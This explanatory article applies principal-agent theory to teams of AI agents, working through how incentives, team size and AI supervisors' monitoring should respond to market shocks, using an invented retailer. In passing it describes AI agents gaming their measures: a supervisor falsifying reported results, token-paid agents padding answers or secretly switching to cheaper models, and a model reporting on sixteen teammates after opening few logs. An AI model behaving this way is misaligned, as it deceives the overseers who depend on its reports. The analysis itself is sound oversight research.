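# How to Oversee Many AI Agents When Market Conditions Change

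## What a principal can change, and what changes around it

AI agents are programs, most of them built on language models, that plan, use software tools and act for long stretches without a person approving each step. Anyone who delegates work to several agents must decide how strongly to reward them for results, how many to assign to a job and how closely to check what they do. Economists have studied these decisions for human workers since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, and a small number of papers now apply their models to AI agents.

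A retailer, for example, might use AI agents to set prices and order stock for a few hundred products. In an ordinary month, revenue is a fair guide to how well they do this. When demand becomes erratic, a news story can sell out one product, a warm week can sharply reduce sales of another, and revenue swings for reasons that have nothing to do with the agents. The retailer could reward the agents differently, run fewer of them, check them more, or change nothing.

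The retailer is invented, but the setting is realistic enough. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (Gross, 2026) reported that executives at Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's had described their uses of AI, including agentic systems, in recent earnings calls. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated supermarket with 96 products, five possible suppliers for each and a daily news feed. The models could read the news but could not see how each story would affect demand or supply. Only two of the seven models, all since superseded, kept the shop open for the full 180 days.

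### What the retailer cannot see

The retailer is the *principal*, the party that delegates work and bears the result. The agents that set prices and place orders are its *worker agents*. A *supervisor* checks them, and may be a member of staff or another model (an *AI supervisor*).

The retailer sees the month's results but not the effort behind them, a problem called *hidden action*. A price that sold well may come from a careful comparison of competitors or from luck. Economists call the consequence moral hazard, which *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes as an agent working less hard on the principal's project than it would on a project of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine. The miner's find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find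 from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard and so doesn't do it, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile, and it raises the owner's expected profit after the bonus to about $1,433.

Rauba and colleagues argue that software does not escape the problem, even though a computer can log everything. An agent works from a limited window of text that its supervisor has not read, how it reaches a decision cannot be read from its parameters, and its written reasoning may be selective or missing. A supervisor could obtain some of this information, but doing so takes resources. For an AI agent, then, "hidden" mostly means that inspection takes resources, and the principal chooses how much to inspect.

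### Effort, reward and monitoring in software

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, defines a machine's effort as the resources it spends on the task. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, by Sreenivas and Larson (2026), the agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to spend (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for), while the principal observes only the quality of the output. For the pricing agent, effort might be the number of competitors' prices it looks up before changing its own. Zhang and colleagues measured something similar, which was how often a model had gathered all the evidence critical to the decision before it placed an order or changed a price. GPT-5.5 did so 97 per cent of the time and Grok-4.3 never did. Grok-4.3 may not have been shirking, though. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that AI agents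 often lack competence, not motivation, and a bonus does little for an agent that doesn't know what to look up.

The incentive to skimp also depends on who pays for the agent's resources. An outside contractor pays for its own agent's resources, so it gains by skimping. If the retailer runs the agent itself, the retailer pays for the compute, and the agent has a reason to economise only if somebody has written a charge for compute into its objective.

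A principal can reward an agent in several ways. It can build a reward into the task, such as a score that rises with profit margin. It can let the agent earn a larger compute budget or permission to place bigger orders. It can also use results to train the model; *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the textbook hidden-action contract to agents that learn by trial and reward. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares a training reward to an incomplete contract. Designers cannot specify everything they want, so nobody can be sure what the agents are optimising.

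Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions for a real reward: the principal must be able to set it and the agent to observe it before acting, it must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report, and it must change what the agent can do or what it gets. A compute budget the agent cannot spend fails the third condition. A line in the prompt promising a bonus fails all three, and in Su's trial such wording had no detectable effect. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly agents respond to real rewards. It is also easy to reward the wrong quantity. Sreenivas and Larson point out that an agent paid by the token gains from padding its answers, overthinking simple problems or quietly running a cheaper model.

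Monitoring covers system logs, a person's review of a sample of decisions, and a second model's review of the first one's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. The retailer might check every order, each Friday's orders, or any order more than double the usual size.

### Three settings and five shocks

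The retailer can adjust three settings. *Incentive strength* (b) is how much an agent's reward rises with each unit of measured performance. *Team size* (n) is the number of worker agents on one project whose performance the principal assesses together. *Monitoring intensity* is the resources spent on checking their work. The total (m) needs to be distinguished from the amount per agent (m/n), because a fixed total leaves less for each agent as the team grows. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 had sixteen teammates to check for misconduct and sometimes opened only a few logs before reporting on the whole team. The *span of control* is the number of agents one supervisor can oversee to a given standard, and Tomašev and colleagues note from research on human organisations that it varies with the goal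 and the domain.

A *shock* is a change in conditions that the principal does not choose. Five kinds matter:

- **Output price (q)**, what the principal earns for each unit the agents produce. A competitor's price war lowers it.
- **Cost of compute (c)**, which governs how fast the cost of effort climbs. It moves with what providers charge.
- **Measurement noise (σ²)**, the part of measured performance that comes from chance and not from what the agents did. The erratic month raises it.
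- **Cost of supervision (k)**, the price of a unit of checking, whether in reviewers' wages or in compute for a checking model.
- **Risk aversion (r)**, how much an agent, or the rule that governs it, gives up to avoid variation in its reward.

Ray argues that AI agents may be risk-averse because a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and lead it to power down. That is plausible for an agent that buys its own compute, but r may be close to zero for one with no budget to lose. Su's model assumes that agents are indifferent to risk.

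Erratic demand is noise only to the extent that the retailer cannot observe it. If comparable shops show the same swing, the retailer can subtract it and work out what its own agents contributed. *Lecture Slides* (Holmstrom, 2016) lists a verifiable disturbance as one case where an agent's risk aversion costs the principal nothing.

### The contract with one agent

We start with a single agent and fixed monitoring. Measured performance is effort plus chance, y = e + ε, where ε averages zero and has variance σ². The principal offers a linear contract, a + by, which pays a fixed amount a plus b for each unit of measured performance. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) uses "linear contract" for a version without the fixed amount, in which the agent receives a set fraction of the principal's reward.

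A linear contract is not always the best one available. In that introduction's example, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any shape earns 3.5. But agents find linear contracts hard to game. Holmstrom contrasts them with monthly sales quotas, under which people work hard when the quota is within reach and slacken once they have passed it. A linear contract pays the same for each additional sale, whenever in the month it is made.

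Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Variable pay has a cost too, if the agent is risk averse. On the usual assumptions (noise follows a bell curve, and the agent's attitude to risk does not depend on how much it has already earned) that cost is r/2 times the variance of its pay, or rb²σ²/2. The contract is therefore worth this much to the agent:

a + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

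The agent chooses e to maximize the total. One more unit of effort earns b and costs ce, so the agent stops where the two are equal, at **e = b/c**. The fixed part doesn't affect effort, and the noise affects it only through the principal's choice of b.

The principal earns q per unit and sets the fixed part a just high enough for the agent to accept. It thereby ends up covering the agent's costs, both of effort and of risk, and keeps:

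qb/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

Raising b slightly adds q/c in revenue, b/c in effort costs and rbσ² in compensation for risk. At the best b the gain equals the two costs, q/c = b/c + rbσ². Multiplying by c and solving for b gives

**b = q/(1 + rcσ²)**

If there is no noise, or the agent is indifferent to risk, b equals q, so the agent receives the full value of each extra unit it produces. The principal then makes its money through the fixed part, which becomes a charge to the agent. In every other case, b is less than q.

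Suppose that in an ordinary month q is 10, c is 1, r is 0.01 and the standard deviation σ is 5, so σ² is 25. Then rcσ² is 0.25, the best b is 8, and the agent supplies 8 units of effort. Revenue is 80, of which 32 compensates the agent for effort and 8 for risk, and the retailer keeps 40. In the erratic month σ doubles to 10 and σ² rises to 100. Now rcσ² is 1 and the best b drops to 5. Effort falls to 5, revenue falls to 50, and the retailer keeps 25. If the retailer had left b at 8, revenue would have stayed at 80, but compensation for risk would have quadrupled to 32 and the retailer would have kept 16.

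This is the theory's standard prediction: more noise, weaker incentives. Ray calls the empirical support for it weak. The same arithmetic covers the other shocks, each starting from the ordinary month:

| Change | Best b | Effort | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Output price halves | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost of compute doubles | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| σ doubles | 5 | 5 | 25 |
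| Risk aversion doubles | 6.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 |

The compute row is the least certain. Sreenivas and Larson get the opposite result from a model in which the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal offers only a share of output, with no fixed payment. For a given language model, their best share is proportional to the square root of the cost per token. It rises as compute gets more expensive because the share is the agent's only incentive to use tokens. Which result fits the retailer depends on whether it can adjust a fixed payment and whether its agents are averse to risk.

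If they don't, the formula gives no reason to weaken incentives in a noisy month, but another reason holds even at r = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, observe that incentive pay also affects how agents divide their attention between tasks, so piece rates for volume can raise volume at the expense of quality. The same problem arises in the supermarket simulation, where a supplier's price is visible immediately but its quality shows up only later, in returns and reviews. An ordering agent with a strong reward for this month's margin will buy cheap goods. Holmstrom advises keeping incentives weak even for the easily measured parts of the work when other parts are hard to monitor.

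### Why close checking and strong rewards go together

In practice, the retailer can lower σ² by paying for better checks, though so far we have treated σ² as outside the retailer's control. Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out that the quality of monitoring depends on the resources committed to it, and that the best incentive contract depends on the monitoring available.

Precise measurement is worth more when an agent's reward depends heavily on measured results, because every lucky or unlucky week then moves the reward, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. The cost of risk, rb²σ²/2, rises with the square of b. Suppose a sampled review would cut the variance in the erratic month from 100 to 50. The review would save the retailer 16 if b is 8, 6.25 if b is 5, and nothing if the payment is flat.

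A retailer that sets b before deciding whether to buy the review can therefore make the wrong choice. If the review costs 7, a retailer that has already cut b to 5 will turn it down, because at that b the review is worth only 6.25. But with the review, the best b is 6.7, and the retailer would keep 33.3 before paying for the review and 26.3 after, compared with 25 without it. It does better by buying the review and cutting b less. The cost of supervision, k, isn't in the one-agent formula, but it still affects incentives because cheaper checking means less noise, and less noise supports a higher b.

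Team size also complicates the choice, because adding agents can make each one's contribution harder to measure. For teams, Ray proposes changing the number of agents and mostly leaving b alone. The three settings affect one another and there are five kinds of shock, so the principal has to decide which setting to change for each shock.

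## Ray's model with a fixed monitor: change the team size, keep the incentives

When several agents work on one project, the principal often sees only their joint result. If the retailer has one agent forecasting demand, another setting prices and a third placing orders, nobody can split the month's margin into three parts. Ray's benchmark model is about this situation. The principal chooses the incentive strength and the team size together, and a fixed monitoring system reports the team's output. (In a second version, an AI supervisor does the monitoring.)

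The model now applied to AI agents was originally about human employees. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008) developed it in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* to explain why evidence on pay shows so little of the predicted link between noisy jobs and weak incentives. They argued that a firm facing more noise can change its teams and leave pay roughly where it was. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2016) added several managers to the model in *Performance monitoring by managerial teams*. Ray's 2025 paper does not list the 2008 paper in its references, though the 2008 abstract already contains both main results, attenuation and invariance.

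Ray mostly adds an interpretation, in which risk aversion can also stand for a preference for safety, and large teams are hard to assess because the agents keep adapting. The equations are the same for people and for software. Ray describes the agents as self-learning, but in the equations each agent chooses its effort once and does not learn.

### One measure for the whole team

Measured performance is now the sum of everyone's effort plus noise, y = e₁ + … + eₙ + ε. The noise ε has variance G(n)σ², where G describes how noise grows with team size. Ray assumes that G(0) = 0 and that G is increasing and strictly convex, so each extra agent adds more noise than the one before. Ray's reason is that coordination and communication problems make a larger team's performance harder to assess. The 2016 paper gives the same reason for human teams, but neither paper offers data to support it.

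Each agent receives a + by. One more unit of its own effort still raises y by one unit, so it still chooses e = b/c, whatever its teammates do. Every agent gets the full b for each unit that anyone produces, unlike in a ten-member partnership that splits its revenue, where each member keeps a tenth of what they add and is tempted to work less. The drawback of a big team is that every agent's reward also carries the whole team's noise, and the principal has to compensate all of them for it.

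The one-agent formula needs only one change, G(n)σ² in place of σ²:

**b(n) = q/(1 + rcG(n)σ²)**

Putting this back into the principal's profit gives

**profit = nqb(n)/(2c)**

A larger n means more agents to profit from but a lower b for all of them. Profit peaks where the two effects balance, which happens when

**nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²)**

G′(n) is the noise that a further agent would add. The left side is zero for an empty team and rises with n because G is convex, so exactly one team size satisfies the condition. Ray's Proposition 1 follows directly. A rise in risk aversion, in the cost of effort or in measurement noise lowers the right side, and the best team gets smaller. (This is not a universal finding: *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* derives larger teams for riskier projects from other assumptions.)

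The output price q does not appear in the condition. Profit is q² times an expression in the other quantities, so a price change scales the profit of every team size by the same factor and does not change the best size.

### Why incentives can stay where they are

A short route to the main result uses the elasticity of noise, η = nG′/G, which is the percentage rise in noise when the team grows by one per cent. Dividing the condition for the best team by G gives rcσ²G = 1/(η − 1), and the formula for b then becomes

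**b = q(1 − 1/η)**

Noise, risk aversion and cost have dropped out, except through their effect on η. If η is the same at every team size, they have no effect on b at all. Functions with a constant elasticity are the power functions, G(n) = An^γ with γ above 1, and for these the solution is

**n = [1/((γ − 1)Arcσ²)]^(1/γ)** and **b = q(γ − 1)/γ**

This is Proposition 3, the invariance result. Ray also proves the converse, that no other kind of G gives it.

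rcσ²G is the principal's spending on compensating agents for risk divided by its spending on compensating them for effort. The principal keeps adding agents until that ratio reaches 1/(γ − 1). If γ is 2, it stops when the two amounts are equal. In a noisier market, it reaches that ratio with fewer agents, but each agent has the same contract as before.

Suppose γ = 2, A = r = c = 1 and q = 10, in arbitrary units. When σ² is 0.01, the best team has 10 agents and the best b is 5. Each agent supplies 5 units of effort, and revenue is 500. The principal pays the agents a total of 125 for effort and 125 for risk, and keeps 250.

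Now σ² rises to 0.04. A principal that changes nothing still earns 500, but the compensation it pays for risk quadruples to 500 and it loses 125. If it keeps all ten agents and re-optimises their incentives, b falls to 2 and it makes 100. If it drops five agents and leaves b at 5, it makes 125. Five agents at b = 5 also produce more in total than ten at b = 2, 25 units against 20.

| Change | Best b with n kept at 10 | Profit | Best n | Best b at that n | Profit |
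|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 250 | 10 | 5 | 250 |
| σ² quadruples | 2 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Risk aversion quadruples | 2 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Cost of effort quadruples | 2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 31.25 |
| Output price halves | 2.5 | 62.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 62.5 |

So a price shock calls for a change in incentives and a noise shock for a change in team size. Effort can change even when incentives don't. When the cost of effort quadruples, b stays at 5 but each agent supplies a quarter as much effort as before.

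Adjusting the team beats adjusting incentives by a quarter, which is a meaningful gain, but adjusting incentives alone recovers 225 of the 250 lost by doing nothing. A principal that cannot resize its team quickly should still adjust incentives.

The same arithmetic applies to the single pricing agent, for which rcσ² was 0.25 in an ordinary month and 1 in an erratic one. With γ = 2 and a second agent available, the retailer would do best with two agents in the ordinary month, keeping 50, and one in the erratic month, keeping 25, with b = 5 in both. It had to cut b from 8 to 5 only because it started with too few agents.

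The contract behind these numbers is odd. With ten agents at b = 5, the principal earns 10 for each unit of output and pays the team 50. It recovers the difference through the fixed part a, which is −225 per agent. An outside contractor would have to pay 225 to join the project, and once everyone had signed, the principal would lose 40 on every further unit the team produced. If the agents are the principal's own and the reward is a score, the −225 is just subtracted from that score. But then the principal isn't paying anyone for bearing risk in the ordinary sense, and it is less clear what r measures.

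### When noise does not follow a power function

Proposition 3 establishes invariance only for some noise functions, although the abstract of Ray's paper presents it as a general result. For other noise functions, Proposition 2 still gives attenuation, meaning that b falls when noise rises, but by less than it would with a fixed team.

Larger teams have a lower b(n), so when the principal responds to noise by cutting the team, b recovers part of what it lost. Whether it could recover more than it lost depends on η, and Ray rules this out by also assuming that η never falls as the team grows. A smaller team then has the same η or a lower one, so b = q(1 − 1/η) cannot end up above its starting point. Power functions, exponentials and polynomials with positive coefficients all meet this condition.

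Convexity alone does not guarantee this result. The function G(n) = n³/(1 + n) is convex, but its elasticity declines from 3 towards 2 as n grows, and the best response to more noise is then a smaller team with slightly stronger incentives. There is no reason to expect G to have this shape, so the example is not much of an objection. But it does show that the direction of the change in b depends on a stronger assumption about G than "bigger teams are disproportionately noisy".

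The function G(n) = eⁿ − 1, where each added agent multiplies the noise by nearly three, gives attenuation without invariance. When rcσ² rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the best team shrinks from about 3.6 agents to 2.7, and b falls from about 0.73 of the output price to 0.65. If the team stayed at its original size, b would fall to about 0.41. Most of the adjustment is still in team size, but a principal that kept b fixed would be making a small mistake.

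### What convexity contributes

If each agent's measured result has its own independent error, the variances add up and the total noise is proportional to team size, G(n) = An. Then nG′ − G is zero at every n, so the condition for a best team size has no solution. With the numbers used above, profit is 2,500 with 100 agents and 4,545 with 1,000. It keeps rising towards 5,000 without reaching it, while b falls towards zero. Nothing else in the model limits the team, because it has no diminishing returns, communication costs between agents or shortage of work.

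When γ is slightly above 1, the best team size is finite but strangely large. At γ = 1.1 the best team has more than 500 agents, each with a b of 0.9. Ray suggests that better reasoning and coordination among agents would lower γ. In the benchmark model, lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 increases the team from 10 agents to 34 and reduces b from 5 to 3.3, so better coordination weakens each agent's incentives. The invariance result means that b stays the same when σ², r or c changes, but not when γ does.

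At the other extreme, one shock affects every agent's result equally. The error in the total is n times the common error, so its variance grows with n² and γ is 2. A demand swing that moves the whole shop is close to this case. After the retailer subtracts the swing that similar shops also show, the remaining errors are likely to be closer to independent. Better benchmarking would therefore reduce both the amount of noise and its convexity, and both changes favour larger teams.

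Most real cases presumably lie between the two. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then G(n) = (1 − ρ)n + ρn². This is not a power function unless ρ is 1, so exact invariance fails, but the best team size has a simple form, n = 1/√(ρrcσ²). With ρ at 0.5 and rcσ² rising from 0.01 to 0.04, the team halves from about 14 to 7 and b moves only from 4.8 to 4.7. The practical advice therefore still holds where the theorem does not apply, provided the errors are fairly correlated.

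A fixed cost per agent can also limit the team. Ray sets what an agent could earn elsewhere to zero and includes no fixed cost for having an agent on the project. Real agents have one, if only for reading their instructions and the state of the project before they start. A fixed cost of F per agent reduces profit by nF. For power functions, b still does not depend on noise or risk aversion, but it now depends on the cost of effort, and the price q now affects team size. With F = 5 in the main example, the best team has 8 agents, or 6 if the price halves.

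With independent errors the effect is stronger. The fixed cost makes a finite team optimal even though G is a straight line, and the best incentive strength is b = √(2cF), which doesn't depend on noise, risk aversion or the output price. At F = 5, b is about 3.2 and the optimal team has 216 agents. Halving the price doesn't change b but cuts the team to 58. So the advice about noise shocks holds up fairly well, but the advice about price shocks reverses, because it assumed that adding agents costs nothing.

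### When the principal can tell agents apart

Convexity matters only because all the agents share one measure. If the principal in the main example could measure its ten agents separately, each with the noise of a team of one, it would set b at 9.9 and keep 495, compared with 250 under the shared measure. Even with two teams of five, measured separately, it would keep 400. Before cutting its team in a noisy month, a principal should ask whether it can divide the work so that the results of each agent or smaller team can be measured separately.

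Ray states that the predictions also hold when the principal rewards agents on individual measures. The proofs in the paper's appendix cover only the shared measure, and extending them to individual measures requires assuming that each agent's own measure becomes noisier as the team grows. That may be true when agents keep changing each other's working conditions, such as when a pricing agent's discounts empty the shelves that an ordering agent has to fill. It is less plausible when agents look after separate product lines, because the one-agent formula then applies to each line, and more noise means a lower b.

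### Identical agents, whole agents, cautious agents

All agents in the model have the same cost c. If costs differ, the formula gives agents with higher costs a lower b. Ray expects noise to shrink a mixed team too, but cannot prove it. Ray also thinks exact invariance is unlikely, though it might hold approximately.

Changing only the team size can also fail badly. Suppose five agents have c = 1 and any number of others have c = 2, with everything else as in the main example. At σ² = 0.01, the best team is the five agents with c = 1, at b = 8, because the noise from a sixth agent, with c = 2, would outweigh its contribution. At σ² = 0.04, the best team is the same five, at b = 5. The same change in σ² affected only the team size in the main example, but here it affects only the incentives.

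Copies of one language model are about as close to identical as workers can be, and a principal can usually run another copy at the same cost. In this respect, Ray's model fits software better than it fits the employees it was written for.

Treating n as continuous does little harm in a team of ten, but it matters a great deal in a team of two. With γ = 2, the principal should move from n agents to n + 1 when rcσ² falls below 1/(n(n + 1)). As long as ten is the best whole number, b stays between 4.7 and 5.2. The best team remains at two agents while rcσ² triples from one sixth to one half, and b falls from 6 to 3.3. The principal then removes the second agent, and b jumps to 6.7. After that, she can't remove anyone without closing the project, so she can respond to further noise only by changing incentives. Many agent teams in use are this size, and for them "change the team, keep the incentives"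 is poor advice for any shock too small to justify removing an agent.

Of the model's assumptions, risk aversion fits AI agents worst. In the main example, the best b is 5 for every positive r, however small, because a smaller r just means a larger team. If r is exactly zero, the best b is 10 and there is no limit to the best team size. These two answers are consistent once something else limits the team. If r is 0.0001, for example, the formula gives a team of 1,000 agents. If the retailer has useful work for only 50, it will run 50 at a b just under 10, and when σ² quadruples it should lower b by less than one per cent and keep all 50. With such a limit on the team, a retailer whose agents hardly mind risk should change almost nothing in a noisy month.

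### Has anyone measured how noise grows?

No published study of AI agents seems to have measured G(n) directly. Doing so would mean holding the agents' effort constant, varying team size and recording how much measured performance varies by chance. Three studies come near this.

The most useful study is Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They gave test questions to teams of up to 30 language-model agents, mostly small open models. They write the variance of a team's number of correct answers as Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the team size, p is the chance that any one agent is right and ρ is the correlation between agents. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), this is the in-between case described above. As N grows, the variance follows a straight line if ρ is zero and a convex curve if ρ is positive and constant. For agents that debated their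 answers, they estimate ρ at 0.85 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.56 on mathematics problems. The same method gives values between 0.02 and 0.35 for three older studies of human groups.

If errors at work were as correlated as these answers, Ray's advice would be nearly exact. At ρ = 0.85, a rise in rcσ² from 0.01 to 0.04 cuts the best team size from about 11 agents to about 5 and lowers b by less than one per cent. These correlations are the best available support for convexity, and they suggest that the assumption suits AI teams better than human ones. But the support is indirect, because the estimates measure how often agents agree, which is not quite the same as how often they are right or wrong together. Agents also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, and a principal who knew which questions were hard could allow for that. The estimates also come from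 test questions, and answering those is very different from running a shop for a month.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing three model families lowered the estimated correlation on the multiple-choice questions from 0.85 to 0.54. The lower correlation would justify a larger team, but a mixed team may violate the assumption that the agents are identical.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points to a different mechanism. It examines chains of agents in which one plans, another solves, a third checks and so on, and measures how reliably a training method can credit each agent for the result. Reliability is how closely the credit estimated from one half of the data matches the credit estimated from the other half, with 1 as a perfect match. It fell from 0.64 in a chain of two agents to 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Reliability fell because the signal, the difference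 that any one agent's choice made to the outcome, shrank in the longer chains. The noise depended on how many trial continuations each decision received and how much their results varied, not on the number of agents. The result for a principal is similar, since it can no longer tell who did what. But the remedy may be different, because more trials per decision reduce the noise without removing agents from the team.

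The third study is weak evidence against convexity. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) ran teams built on GPT-5.6 models three times each on 200 programming tasks. A team's score on the same task changed by roughly 0.06 on average between runs, and the scores of teams with four or five workers did not consistently vary more than those of teams with two. This run-to-run variation is closer to what Ray's noise term means than what the other two studies measured, and it shows no sign of the growth the model needs. The evidence is weak because the teams also had different instructions and a range of two to five workers is too narrow to reveal a curve.

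A principal with a simulator could test whether Ray's reason for cutting the team in a noisy month applies to its own case. The retailer could replay one past month many times with two, four and eight agents and compare the variance in margins. If the variance doubles each time the team doubles, the errors are independent and Ray's reason does not apply. If it quadruples, γ is about 2 and the reason holds.

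## Ray's model with an AI supervisor: what happens to monitoring

In the benchmark model, the principal must accept whatever noise the monitoring system leaves in the team's results. The second half of Ray's paper lets the principal pay for better measurement by hiring a supervisor, possibly an AI, that does an amount m of checking at a cost of k per unit. The variance of measured performance is then G(n)σ²/m instead of G(n)σ², so doubling the checking halves the variance.

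Ray describes a supervisor that gives the workers feedback, improves their strategies and helps them coordinate. In the equations, the supervisor only makes their joint output easier to measure. It is also self-interested, and the principal can't see how much it checks. The hidden-action problem therefore applies to both the workers and the supervisor.

### Why the supervisor checks at all

The supervisor's contract has the same form as the workers', α + βy, where y is the team's measured output. Checking does not raise y on average, so the supervisor earns no more by doing it. It does get steadier pay. Ray gives the supervisor the same risk aversion as the workers, and it chooses m to minimise the cost of checking plus the cost of risk:

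km + rβ²G(n)σ²/(2m)

The first term rises with m and the second falls. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

**m = βσ√(rG(n)/(2k))**

For a given β, the supervisor checks more when it is more risk-averse, the noise is greater or the team is larger, because each of these makes its pay less steady.

Oddly, the supervisor checks only because it dislikes risk. Liang and colleagues (2016) point out that it would check just as much if its pay depended on the noise ε alone and not on the workers' output. A supervisor with a hundredth of the workers' risk aversion would need a β ten times as large to do the same checking, and a risk-neutral one would do none at any β.

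The model also assumes that the supervisor can't falsify y. An AI supervisor that helps produce the measure its reward depends on could steady that reward by reporting the expected figure every month, or raise it by reporting a higher one. Liang and colleagues mention the alternative of rewarding the supervisor on a separate signal of how much it checked, but leave it out because it would make the model too complex. The retailer could get such a signal by planting known errors among the orders and counting how many the supervisor finds.

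### How the principal sets the two rewards

A higher β buys more checking, which lowers the risk that the workers bear and so the compensation they need. The principal also has to compensate the supervisor. Since the supervisor's cost of checking equals its cost of risk, the total is 2km. The workers' compensation for risk is nrb²G(n)σ²/(2m). The principal's best choice makes these two amounts equal, and comparing them with the supervisor's own condition gives

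**β = b√(n/2)**

At that β, the supervisor and the workers' risk together cost the principal 2bσ√(nrkG(n)). Raising b slightly adds nq/c in revenue, nb/c in effort costs and 2σ√(nrkG(n)) in these supervision and risk costs. Setting the gain equal to the costs gives

**b(n) = q − 2cσ√(rkG(n)/n)** and **profit = nb(n)²/(2c)**

Ray proves that exactly one team size maximises this profit, and Proposition 4 shows that the best team shrinks when noise, risk aversion, the workers' cost of effort or the cost of supervision rises. Proposition 6 restores the invariance result. If noise follows a power function, and only then, the best b is q(γ − 1)/γ, the same as without a supervisor, and the cost of supervision k joins the list of things that don't affect it. The best team size is

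**n = [q/(2γcσ√(Ark))]^(2/(γ − 1))**

Proposition 5 covers other noise functions. Attenuation still holds for the workers' b, but not for the supervisor's β. Profit equals β²/c, so the team size that maximizes profit also maximizes β. Near that maximum, a small change in team size barely changes β, so resizing the team doesn't soften the effect of a small shock on β. From this, Ray derives the testable prediction that supervisors' rewards should vary more than workers' rewards.

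The text accompanying Ray's simulations swaps the two rewards. It describes the supervisor's bonus as depending only on γ, but in the propositions and the solved equations, the workers' bonus is the one that depends only on γ.

### A noisier month, with a supervisor

Adding a supervisor whose checking costs 25 per unit to the earlier ten-agent example (γ = 2, A = r = c = 1, q = 10 and σ = 0.10) increases the best team size from 10 agents to 25. The workers' b is 5, the supervisor's β is 17.7, and the supervisor does 6.25 units of checking. Revenue is 1,250, of which the workers' effort, the workers' risk, the supervisor and the principal's profit each account for 312.5.

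Suppose σ now rises to 0.15. If the principal changes nothing, the supervisor increases its checking to 9.4 because its pay has become riskier, and the extra compensation for checking and risk uses up all the profit. If the principal keeps all 25 agents and changes only the rewards, b falls to 2.5, checking falls to 4.7 and profit is about 78. If the principal cuts the team to about 11 agents, b stays at 5, checking falls to about 2.8 and profit is about 139.

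A supervisor on an unchanged contract responds to noise by checking more, but the principal does best by having it check less. Ray acknowledges that this seems counterintuitive and explains that a smaller team needs less supervision, so the principal can cut the supervisor's incentive.

| Change | Best n | b | β | Total monitoring (m) | Monitoring per agent (m/n) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
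| None | 25 | 5 | 17.7 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 312.5 |
| σ rises from 0.10 to 0.15 | 11.1 | 5 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 0.25 | 138.9 |
| Risk aversion rises from 1 to 2.25 | 11.1 | 5 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 0.25 | 138.9 |
| Cost of supervision doubles | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 0.125 | 156.3 |
| Workers' cost of effort doubles | 6.25 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 39.1 |
| Output price rises from 10 to 12 | 36 | 6 | 25.5 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 648 |

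The last row shows that the best team size now changes with price, which it did not in the benchmark model. Checking costs money, and the principal pays for more of it when output is worth more. Better measurement then supports a larger team. A 20 per cent rise in price increases the best team size by 44 per cent and more than doubles both total monitoring and profit.

Ray treats c and k as the costs of the hardware that the workers and the supervisor run on. If the compute for both comes from the same market, the two costs move together and their effects multiply. Halving both in this example raises the best team size from 25 agents to 200 and total monitoring from 6.25 to 200. The directions of these changes may be sensible, but their sizes should not be taken literally.

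### The amount of checking per agent

Ray reports total monitoring and not monitoring per agent, which is easy to work out. Putting β = b√(n/2) into the supervisor's choice of m gives m = (bσ/2)√(nrG(n)/k). The formula for b can be rearranged as σ√(rG(n)/n) = (q − b)/(2c√k). Dividing m by n and substituting gives

**m/n = b(q − b)/(4ck)**

This holds for any noise function and any team size, as long as the principal has set the rewards well. With a power function and the best team size, q − b equals q/γ, so

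**m/n = bq/(4cγk)**

Monitoring per agent does not depend on noise or risk aversion, either directly or through b. More noise or more risk aversion therefore reduces total monitoring only by reducing the number of agents. The supervisor still checks each remaining agent as much as before. Monitoring per agent should change when output becomes more valuable or when effort or supervision becomes more costly.

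As a simple rule, the retailer could set a review budget for each agent and keep that budget unchanged in an erratic month. The rule works even without an exact power function. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same rise in σ cuts the best team size from about 50 agents to 22, but monitoring per agent stays within 0.1% of 0.25.

That result requires the team to shrink. Suppose the retailer has useful work for only 25 agents. At σ = 0.05 it would like 100 but runs 25, with b at 7.5 and total monitoring at 4.7. When σ doubles to 0.10, it keeps all 25, lowers b to 5 and raises total monitoring to 6.25, so monitoring per agent rises too. This happens whenever the team size stays the same and b starts above half the output price and does not fall far below it, because the product b(q − b) is largest when b is half that price. Extra copies of an AI agent cost little and useful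 work is limited, so a full team with a high b may be the usual situation.

### Paying for checking that nobody sees

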